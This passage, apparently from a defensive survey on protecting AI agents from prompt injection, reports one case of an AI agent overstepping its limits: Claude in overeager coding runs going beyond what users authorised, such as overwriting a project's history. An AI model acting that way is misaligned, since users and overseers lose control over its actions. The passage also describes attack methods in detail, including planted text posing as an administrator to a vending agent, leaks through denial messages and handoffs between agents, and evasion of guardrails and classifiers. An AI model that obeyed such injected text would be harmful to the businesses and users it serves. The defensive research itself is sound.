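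To find messages like this, Man and colleagues ran a guardrail against an attacker for several rounds. Both kept written lists of lessons, and the attacker received every denial. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time against a silent guardrail and 39.3% against one with hand-written rules for explaining its decisions. The rate was 31.1% with the learned messages, and agents under attack completed 9.8 percentage points more user tasks than they did with the silent guardrail.

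This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to isolating how much a refusal helps an attacker, because the attacker could tell in every condition that the guardrail had blocked something, and mainly the explanation varied. The attacker could rewrite both the user's messages and the tools' output, so the nine-point increase may not apply to someone who can only send an invoice. The guardrail's decisions probably matter more than its wording. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, attacks succeeded 66.3% of the time with no guardrail, and between 6.3% and 19.5% of the time with the trained guardrail, depending on which model ran it.

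Giving a full explanation to the agent but not to outsiders doesn't keep it secret if the agent is hijacked, because the agent can pass it on. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a hijacked agent that tries to read a salary record. The software denies the request with a reason, which reveals that the record exists and is protected. The agent then includes this information in an email to the attacker. A system that only tracks where protected data goes would miss the leak, because the agent never received the record.

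Chinaei's defence records each denial and treats the agent's next tool call as possibly influenced by it, so a strict rule can stop the email. The defence blocked the attack in a test of three scenarios. This shows that the mechanism can work, but it does not show how often it would stop honest agents. Some false alarms are inevitable, because an agent may have a good reason to write to someone just after a denial.

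Timing needs the same treatment as wording, because delays alone let the supplier in the invoice example narrow down the payment limit. If the company paid every approved invoice on Fridays, most of the difference in payment time between small and large invoices would disappear, provided the finance manager had finished reviewing the large ones by then. But honest suppliers would wait up to a week for money the agent could have sent immediately.

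### Hiding scores and reasoning

A provider can return only its decision and withhold the guardrail's score, the model's token probabilities and the reasoning trace. An attacker then can't tell an attempt that almost worked from one that wasn't close.

The strongest evidence that hiding a model's reasoning helps comes from Kaneko and Baldwin's work on chatbots. Hiding it mattered much less when Kurakin and colleagues tested agents, probably because their attacker could still see a graded score. A provider that hides the reasoning but leaves such a score visible may therefore gain little.

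Hiding the score doesn't stop a patient attacker. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes attacks on image classifiers that use only the label, though they take many queries. The attacker starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually changes it to look more like the picture they want misclassified, checking at each step that the label is still wrong.

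Hiding token probabilities and reasoning traces makes developers' work harder, because probabilities help them see how sure a model is and traces can help them find out why an agent did something odd. Kaneko and Baldwin present their work as a way to weigh such benefits against the security risk of disclosure. A company can keep some of the benefits by storing probabilities and traces in logs that its own staff can read, but this doesn't help a customer whose agent has refused a legitimate job.

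### Partial answers instead of flat refusals

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow. Earlier models had learned to decide from the user's request whether to comply or refuse. The new training judges the answer instead. Each answer gets a reward of

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. A flat refusal earns little, because it helps nobody, while a refusal that explains itself and suggests a safe alternative can earn more.

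Under the older method, an attacker could guess from a refusal that new wording might work. In one example, OpenAI's o3 answered a neutrally worded question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious version that asked for the same information. Rewording should help less against a model that judges its own answer, since the answer contains the same dangerous details however the question is worded.

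OpenAI compared the methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests that could be innocent or harmful and 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of answers safe from the model trained with the new method, against 87% from the refusal-trained model. They judged the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

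These tests used chat prompts and measured safety and helpfulness, not what an attacker could learn. A partial answer may be harder to read as a clear yes or no, but it also shows which details the model leaves out, and a stated reason can reveal the rule. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later paper, adds explanations and alternatives to refusals without moving the boundary between answering and refusing. These additions help honest users, but they probably also help attackers map the boundary.

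The method also has no obvious equivalent for a single payment, which either goes through or doesn't. An agent can still do part of a larger task, as when the accounts agent pays the genuine invoices and leaves the suspicious one. The company's suppliers then get paid, but the fraudster still sees that no money has arrived.

### Random and changing decisions

Adding random errors to an agent's decisions makes each answer less informative, but the company then sometimes pays invoices it should have checked. A safer version adds only errors that make the agent more cautious. For example, the accounts agent could escalate every invoice above the limit and a random tenth of those below it.

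Escalating a random tenth of small invoices does little to hide the limit. An escalation no longer proves that the amount was over the limit, but a payment still proves that it was within it. A fraudster searching 1,024 possible limits would need at least about 13 invoices instead of 10. The larger benefit is that the finance manager now inspects some small invoices. If a fraudster sent ten false ones, the manager would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one. However, the manager would also have to read a tenth of the honest small invoices.

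The company could also change the payment limit regularly. Yao and colleagues, who copied the guardrails of commercial chatbots, suggest changing a guardrail's rules over time so that a copy goes out of date, but they did not test this. If the limit changes every day but always stays between $2,000 and $3,000, a fraudster can bill $1,999 and stay under it without knowing that day's limit. A changing limit would also make it harder for users to predict when the agent will ask them something.

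### Misleading the attacker

A more aggressive defence makes a failed attack look successful. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) use it against automated jailbreaks, in which one model writes prompts, another judges the replies, and the search stops when the judge rates a reply as successful. They argue that ordinary refusals help the search because the attacking model can learn from each one what to change.

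Their system, ProAct, waits until the protected model refuses a request. A second model then writes a reply that looks like the forbidden material but contains nothing harmful, for example by putting innocent text into a code. A third model plays the attacker's judge and sends the fake back for revision until it is convincing. If S_j is 1 when the attacker's judge accepts a reply and S_g is 1 when the reply is really harmful, ProAct looks for replies that maximise

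S_j × (1 − S_g)

This is 1 only for a harmless reply that fools the judge.

Zhao and colleagues tested the ProAct defence against four attack methods on six models, all well behind today's strongest. On one standard set of harmful requests, ProAct cut the success rate of a simple attack on a small Qwen model from 90% to 0%. It was much less effective against X-Teaming, an attack that works through a longer conversation. On another set of requests, X-Teaming's success rate against the same model fell only from 97% to 78%. ProAct worked best alongside a filter on the model's output. With GPT-4.1 mini as the target, X-Teaming succeeded 8% to 26% of the time against the filter alone and 0% to 2% of the time when ProAct was added.

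The attack methods ran with their original settings, and GPT-4.1 mini did both the attacking and the judging. An attacker who expected fakes could check apparent successes more carefully or keep searching after the first one. The results therefore show that the defence disrupts existing automated searches, but not how long it would work once attackers knew about it.

ProAct did not reduce the models' scores on a standard test of following instructions, but it acts only when a model refuses, and such a test contains little that a model would refuse. ProAct is worse for people whose legitimate requests the model refuses. Instead of a refusal, after which they can rephrase or go elsewhere, they could get a convincing answer that is nonsense.

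Faking success is even harder with agents. The accounts agent could reply that it has paid the false invoice, but the fraudster would check the bank account. A false confirmation could also mislead the company's own staff, or an honest supplier whose invoice the agent had misjudged.

### Limits on attempts

Limiting attempts reduces how many signals an attacker can collect without changing the signals themselves. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, shows how much repeated attempts can matter. It tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each and gave the attacker up to 64 attempts per task, starting with a ready-made injection.

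The ready-made injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. With the remaining attempts, the attacker raised its success rate to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five models. The attacker succeeded less often when the agent had to change something in an application than when it only had to give a false answer. The rates for application changes were 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

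A limit of one attempt would not necessarily hold attackers to 4%. The first injection did poorly because nobody had fitted it to the agent, and an attacker who had practised elsewhere would arrive with a better one. A capable attacker can also succeed within a small limit. When Man and colleagues allowed five attempts per scenario, with the attacker able to adapt during each one, agents without a guardrail carried out the harmful task in 78.4% of scenarios.

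Honest users often need many requests, so a company would do better to limit blocked actions than requests in general, much as Claude Code stops after several blocks in a row. But if blocks count against the account in which they occur, anyone who can plant text that triggers them can use up a victim's allowance and stop the agent. A business customer may lose a day's work this way, at no loss to the attacker. Limits are easier to justify on new accounts, which have no established work to interrupt.

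### Looking for a series of similar attempts

A single test query can look innocent when a series of them does not. Chen, Carlini and Wagner used this to protect image classifiers, whose attackers typically send long runs of nearly identical pictures. Their system stores each account's recent queries and compares every new one with them. It calculates the average distance to the k most similar earlier queries:

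d(x) = (1/k) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(x_i)‖

Here x is the new image and each x_i is one of its k nearest neighbours. E is a neural network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, trained to give an image and a slightly rotated copy similar lists. If d(x) falls below a threshold, the system treats the query as part of an attack and closes the account.

The ban can take effect at once or after a random number of further queries. The delay hides which query gave the attacker away. Chen and colleagues measured success by how many accounts an attacker would have to open, because they assumed that each account requires something such as a valid credit card or phone number. They also designed attacks that alter each query before sending it, to disguise the series of queries, and reported that the defence still worked.

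Chen and colleagues set their detection threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it. At that rate, a service with a million honest queries a day would get about 1,000 false alarms, and they accept that a real service might need a lower rate. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) later showed that choosing a better threshold can't remove this problem, by deriving upper limits on how many attacks such a system can detect at a given rate of false alarms. A looser threshold catches more attackers but also flags more honest users.

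All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and agents are likely to be harder to protect this way. Honest users often give an agent similar inputs. A company's invoices look alike from month to month, and a developer fixing a bug may run nearly the same task fifty times. Attackers can also express one instruction in very different words. Kurakin and colleagues' attacker divides its work among eight teams, most of which start from different approaches, so its attempts may look less alike than an office's invoices. A detector might work better if it compared the actions the attempts are meant to cause, such as sending money to the same new account.

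Storing queries also raises a privacy concern. Chen and colleagues keep only the short list of numbers for each image, and only for a limited time. A detector that compared agents' records across customers would have to handle the emails, contracts and payments in them.

### What these defences can't hide

An attacker can learn from whether an action took effect. Man and colleagues assume that the attacker can always see this, even when the guardrail is silent. That alone can be enough to refine an attack, as it was in Ma and colleagues' tests, where the attacker saw only a count of successes. A company can slow such an attacker by holding the first payment to any new supplier for a week. Six rounds of revision would then take six weeks, but every genuine new supplier would also wait an extra week for its first payment.

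An attacker can also practise out of the defender's sight. Chen and colleagues note that their detector cannot, by definition, catch someone who trains a similar classifier at home, develops an attack against it and sends only the finished version. An attacker can do the same with an open model or a copied guardrail. The attack may not work on the real agent, as Shafran and colleagues found when they moved their blocking documents from one model to another. But an attack that works only some of the time may be enough for someone with many possible victims.

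An attacker can get around a per-account limit on attempts by using more accounts. If the limit is 20 attempts and an attack needs 200, the attacker needs ten accounts. How much this deters the attacker depends on what an account costs and what the attack is worth. An injection on a public page may not need any accounts, because every customer whose agent reads the page gives the attacker another attempt. Each customer's record shows only one attempt, so the provider would have to link sessions that read the same page to notice the pattern.

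### How much should companies publish?

The people an agent is supposed to protect are among those who most need to know how it behaves. A user who knows that an agent always asks before paying will notice when it pays without asking. Developers need a clear code for a refusal so that their software doesn't treat a missing answer as a clean result. The usage-policy refusal quoted in *Permission Denied* includes advice to developers to set up a second model to take over.

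Auditors also need to see refusals and know how often those refusals are mistaken. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* tests whether models follow the refusal rules they state. Because Azure's error message named the content filter, the researchers could record that the filter had blocked a prompt before the model answered. A uniform refusal would have hidden the filter's role from both the researchers and an attacker.

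Supporters of openness can also argue that secrecy often fails. System prompts leak, attackers can learn the defaults from test accounts, and a determined attacker has more time to look for a rule than an ordinary user does. Outside researchers also find flaws that companies miss, as they did with Claude Code's allowlist. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key (Kerckhoffs's principle).

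The case for withholding details is that they can help an attacker even if they don't determine whether the attack succeeds. Hand-written explanations raised attack success by nine points in Man and colleagues' comparison, and the string that Anthropic published for developers became a way to stop Claude. Keeping a detail private may only delay an attacker, but a delay gives the company more chances to notice the attempts. A detail is also hard to withdraw once people have copied it.

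Much of this disagreement goes away when the information is sorted by how precisely it describes a decision. A general policy, such as "the agent asks before it pays a new supplier", is very useful to users, and an attacker learns little from it that one test wouldn't show. Companies should normally publish such policies. They should normally publish overall error rates too, since an average doesn't show how the agent will treat a particular injection. Rates for narrow categories need more care, because they could show an attacker where the guardrail is weakest.

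An exact threshold, such as a payment limit, is different because the finance manager and the company's auditors need to know it but suppliers don't. Publishing it would save a fraudster from having to search for it. The company can disclose it under a confidentiality agreement and change it if it leaks. However, rules that are the same in every copy of a product, such as a coding agent's default allowlist, can't stay private.

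Live feedback on each attempt deserves the most caution, because it is about the attacker's own input and arrives in time to improve the next attempt. The evidence for withholding it is also stronger than the evidence for keeping general policies secret, which none of these experiments tested. But an honest user whose task has just failed needs some explanation. Man and colleagues' rule is a reasonable compromise. Under it, the explanation describes the problem in terms of what the user asked for, and leaves out how the guardrail detected it and any condition an attacker could meet just by claiming something. In the invoice example, the finance manager would see that an invoice has no matching purchase order, while the supplier would get the same "under review" notice that every supplier gets.

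## Which defences hold when the attacker knows the rules?

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Kerckhoffs's principle is that only a system's key should have to stay secret. A key suits this role because it is short and random. An attacker who has read the whole design still has to guess the key, and if it leaks, a company can issue another without replacing the software.

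A language model has no secret key, and its response to a planted instruction depends on billions of weights, so nobody can calculate how many guesses an attacker would need to find wording that works. Some defences try to add a secret. DataSentinel, for example, gives a model a hidden phrase to repeat and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of an injection. In their study of task alignment, He and colleagues describe an injection that took over the agent while the model still repeated the phrase, so the attacker never had to learn it.

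The principle applies more easily to the software around the model. He and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, which are the closest thing an agent has to keys. For the accounts agent, these include the password that authorises payments and the login that proves a message came from the finance manager. A good test of a defence is to ask what the fraudster would still lack after reading all the company's documentation.

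### Checks outside the model

Suppose the payment software looks up the purchase order itself and rejects any payment without one. Text that persuades the agent to skip its own check then doesn't help the fraudster, because the software still checks and never reads the text. A fraudster who knows this rule needs a real purchase order, which means getting into the company's purchasing system. The software must also check the payee, or the fraudster could quote a genuine supplier's order number and have the money sent to a different account.

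*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when an agent's own judgement is the main check. OpenAI trained the GPT-Red model to write injections and tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The model got a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack used made-up details to present the sender as a trusted administrator. Software that verified the sender's login before changing a price would have rejected the change, however convincing the message was.

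Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. The accounts agent needs to pay suppliers already on the company's books, but not to add suppliers or change their bank details. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents a way to limit what agents can do with delegated authority, tests such controls by inserting the malicious tool call directly, as if an injection had already taken over the model. This is a fair way to apply Kerckhoffs's principle, because a good result can't be due to an attacker failing to find the right words. The controls reduced utility by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

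Sandboxing runs the agent's tools in an isolated environment, cut off from the rest of the computer and the network unless someone grants access. Anthropic describes this as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that uses the network breaks the isolation. Each grant of access can also allow more than was intended. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an agent with permission to send email can leak sensitive data in an email that looks ordinary.

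*Kairos* (2026) describes a system that can hold back an agent's actions before they affect the outside world. Its developers tested it with Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack, which revised its injections to target this particular defence. The injections succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. When there was no attack, the agent completed 51.7% of tasks with the defence and 53.3% without it. Under attack, the defence reduced task completion from 55.5% to 37.1%, and the largest drop was in tasks where the system held back more than one action.

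### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Information-flow control tracks where each piece of data came from and limits what it may influence. Its use in agents builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

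CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), turns the plan into a program. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of what he considered alarmingly little progress. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that the privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. From these it writes a short Python program, which an interpreter runs. For the accounts agent, a simplified program might look like this:

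```
for invoice in read_invoices():
    number = quarantined_model("Copy the order number", invoice)
    order = find_purchase_order(number)
    if order.is_open:
        pay(order.supplier_account, order.amount)
    else:
        ask_finance_manager(invoice)
```

The privileged model writes this program before any model reads an invoice. The fraudster's text may make the quarantined model ignore its instructions, but that model can't edit the program, even if the fraudster has read all of it in advance. An invoice can affect which branch the program takes, but it can't add a branch that pays without an order.

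The fraudster can still influence the data. For instance, the quarantined model might return a false order number. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and can check a security policy before every tool call. One natural policy is that payment details must not depend on anything in an invoice, but a strict tracker would then block every payment. The program above takes the account and the amount from the company's own records, but it finds those records by using a number from the invoice, so the tracker would treat them as untrusted too.

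The company would have to make an exception for order numbers, on the grounds that a false one can at worst make the company pay a genuine supplier for a genuine order. Somebody has to work out such exceptions for each kind of task, and an attacker who has read them can look for one that allows too much.

FIDES, a Microsoft design, keeps the usual agent loop but hides untrusted text from the planning model. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, assume from the start that attackers know the agent's configuration, including its system prompt and tool descriptions. FIDES gives every piece of data a label. When it combines two pieces, a and b, the result gets the more restrictive label:

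label(a and b) = label(a) ⊔ label(b)

One label marks whether data is trusted, and combining trusted data with untrusted data produces untrusted data. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Two basic policies use these labels. One allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it, and the other allows information to go only to people who may read it.

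When the accounts agent opens an invoice, FIDES stores the untrusted fields as variables and shows the planning model only their names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool unread, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents in a fixed format. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on the answer.

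A fraudster can still succeed when the quarantined model can return only one bit. If the model is asked whether the invoice matches a purchase order, the planted text only has to make it answer yes. It would be safer to have the model copy out the order number and let ordinary software do the comparison, as in the program above.

### What the separation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent with no policies carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES allowed 21 without its policies and none with them. The injections followed a fixed template, which would be a weak test of a filter but matters less here because the policies depend on where the data came from, not on its wording. The table shows the share of user tasks completed without an attack.

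| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent with policies also allowed no injections, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks under the same policies, except in travel. Some of the remaining failures came from GPT-4o mixing up variables, and a better model would reduce them. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

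Several groups have rerun CaMeL to compare it with their own designs. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

Developers of rival systems have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully, and part of the loss comes from the models it runs on. *MetaPermit* examined 5,581 attacked runs in which CaMeL stopped the attack but left the user's task unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls, often because the model hadn't produced a program CaMeL could run. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who extended CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the loss from their version tended to shrink with more capable models and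 was modest for the strongest.

Better models still won't be able to do tasks that a policy forbids. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses related designs that, as their developers acknowledge, prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This restriction matters little to a company that always pays invoices in the same way, but it rules out most of what someone wants from an assistant that reads their mail and deals with whatever comes up.

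### What the separation leaves open

Neither design ensures that a summary is true. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent takes only the steps the user asked for, so the basic policies allow the attack. The count of zero successful injections leaves out attacks that only changed text in this way. A stricter policy could also require the contents of a message to be trusted, but then the agent could not send anyone a summary of outside mail.

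A false summary matters most when a person bases a decision on it. If the finance manager sees only the quarantined model's description of an invoice, the fraudster can control that description. The manager should see the purchase order and the supplier's registered account next to the original invoice.

Protection can also fail where one agent hands work to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents each ran CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The coordinating agent put a summary of the database into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent therefore trusted an instruction hidden in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues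 fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a wider test, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with the fix.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, which doesn't cover the ordinary retry loop around its interpreter. Whether a policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, such as a bank balance, so each retry can reveal one bit of that secret. The researchers also built an agent on a system whose tracking they had proved sound, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. Their proof, like most in this field, doesn't rule out a run leaking something by failing to finish.

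Agents that work from a screen are harder to protect, because anything on the page can affect where they click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to such agents. An added check on what the agent saw had trouble telling fake cookie banners from real ones without also disrupting ordinary tasks. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times.

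### Escalation under published rules

According to TechSpot, CaMeL can block an action that breaks one of its policies or ask the user to confirm it. A company can safely tell everyone that a person reviews such actions, as long as that person is hard to fool. But people who approve requests all day stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, compared with 93% in the company's earlier post. Most requests are probably harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes and only 3% of individual requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

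To compare people with the classifier that replaces them in auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers blocked 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

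The testers were also a poor backup for the classifier, catching only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. A command that looks harmless to the classifier may also look harmless to a tired person.

Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study. The conditions probably made people perform worse than they would in their own work. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for, and they had no code of their own to lose. A developer working on a company's live database might read more carefully. Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with the study, but they cover only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and users had chosen the mode themselves.

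Anthropic also doesn't report that anyone adapted the commands to the classifier. The 89% therefore measures how well the classifier catches obvious dangers, and an attacker who had practised against it could do better. Two outside evaluations come closer to testing it against such an attacker. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't describe a further round in which Apollo adapted its attacks to the stronger version.

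The other evaluator, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the attacker got no feedback from the models under test. The result is also weak evidence about the classifier, because even without it only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

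An earlier evaluation tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude, with no attacker involved, had been overeager and gone beyond what an employee asked for. The classifier missed 17% of them (about nine), though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that someone who already reviewed every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

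One command prints the classifier's full list of more than twenty default reasons to block an action, so anyone can read its rules. The classifier is protected partly because it never receives tool results, where hostile text enters. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a web address and the agent tries to do so, the classifier receives the attempted action but no request for it from the user. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, because a hijacked agent could produce persuasive ones. Authorisation has to come from the user's messages, which an outsider planting text in a file can't write, even if they know the rules.

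This also leaves the classifier without information it sometimes needs. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. The problem would be worse for the accounts agent. A classifier that saw only the instruction to pay matching invoices and a payment of $2,400 could not tell whether the money was going to a supplier's account. The payment software has the supplier list, so it is better placed to check.

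### Training against attackers who adapt

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore injections. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play with several defending models, so that they all improved together. In each round, GPT-Red gets a goal and a place to plant text, such as one search result. It tries attacks on a defending model, sometimes sees everything the model did in response, and submits a final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if that version works. The defending model earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, which discourages it from refusing everything.

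A preliminary experiment measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the results of earlier attempts. The same attacking model made the same number of attempts either independently or in sequence, seeing each result before trying again. It succeeded more often when it saw the results, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. The experiment used direct injection, but it isolates the value of feedback better than most tests on agents do.

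An attacker trained against only one defending model often repeated a narrow set of tricks. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine models, it learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one model did not always work on the others.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red's attacks then succeeded against it less than 4% of the time in scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, which the training had not included. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks using one difficult kind of direct injection, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On scenarios and attacks that OpenAI had held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts.

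OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 mostly against the attacker that had helped to train it, and a different attacker may find different weaknesses. In tests by Trajectory Labs, 19% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no reviewer, and 5.8% succeeded with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on. Anthropic, a competitor, paid for those tests, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. But most of the weakness appeared in web browser tasks that the agent did using screenshots, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training with images.

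Training a model on attacks from a more successful attacker does not always make it more resistant. In *PIPETTE*, He and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen model, each on attacks from a different automated attacker. One attacker had succeeded in 69% of its attempts during training and the other in 33%. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the model trained on the first attacker's output, compared with 27.5% against the other model. The more successful attacker had found one approach that worked and kept rewording it, so the model trained on its attacks learned to resist little else.

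He and colleagues break each successful attack into reusable strategies and reward the attacker for finding one they haven't already collected. They also correct the defending model word by word, so that it learns which part of its response went wrong and doesn't simply abandon suspicious tasks. An attacker who knew the defence and could revise each injection after seeing the result succeeded in 0% to 10% of AgentDojo cases, depending on the model. The models still completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as before.

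These are good results against a well-informed attacker, but they don't offer the guarantee that withholding a permission does. Argon, a newer and stronger model, still failed in about a third of Kurakin and colleagues' harmless scenarios.

### Limiting what a successful injection can do

In March 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should assume some manipulation will succeed and design agents accordingly. It wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people use on each other. To catch them, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

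OpenAI borrows a method from software security that looks for a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. An attack usually needs both. The accounts agent has to read invoices, so the company using it can't remove the source and has to control the sink, which is the payment.

A limit on each payment is not enough if the fraudster can send many invoices. Suppose the limit is $2,500 and one false invoice in a hundred gets through. A fraudster who sends 1,000 invoices just below the limit can expect about $25,000. If the payment software also limits total payments to new suppliers to $5,000 a week, even a fraudster who knows both limits can't take more than that. But the weekly limit also covers honest new suppliers, so if a fraudster used it up on Monday, they would have to wait until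 the following week unless the finance manager stepped in to pay them.
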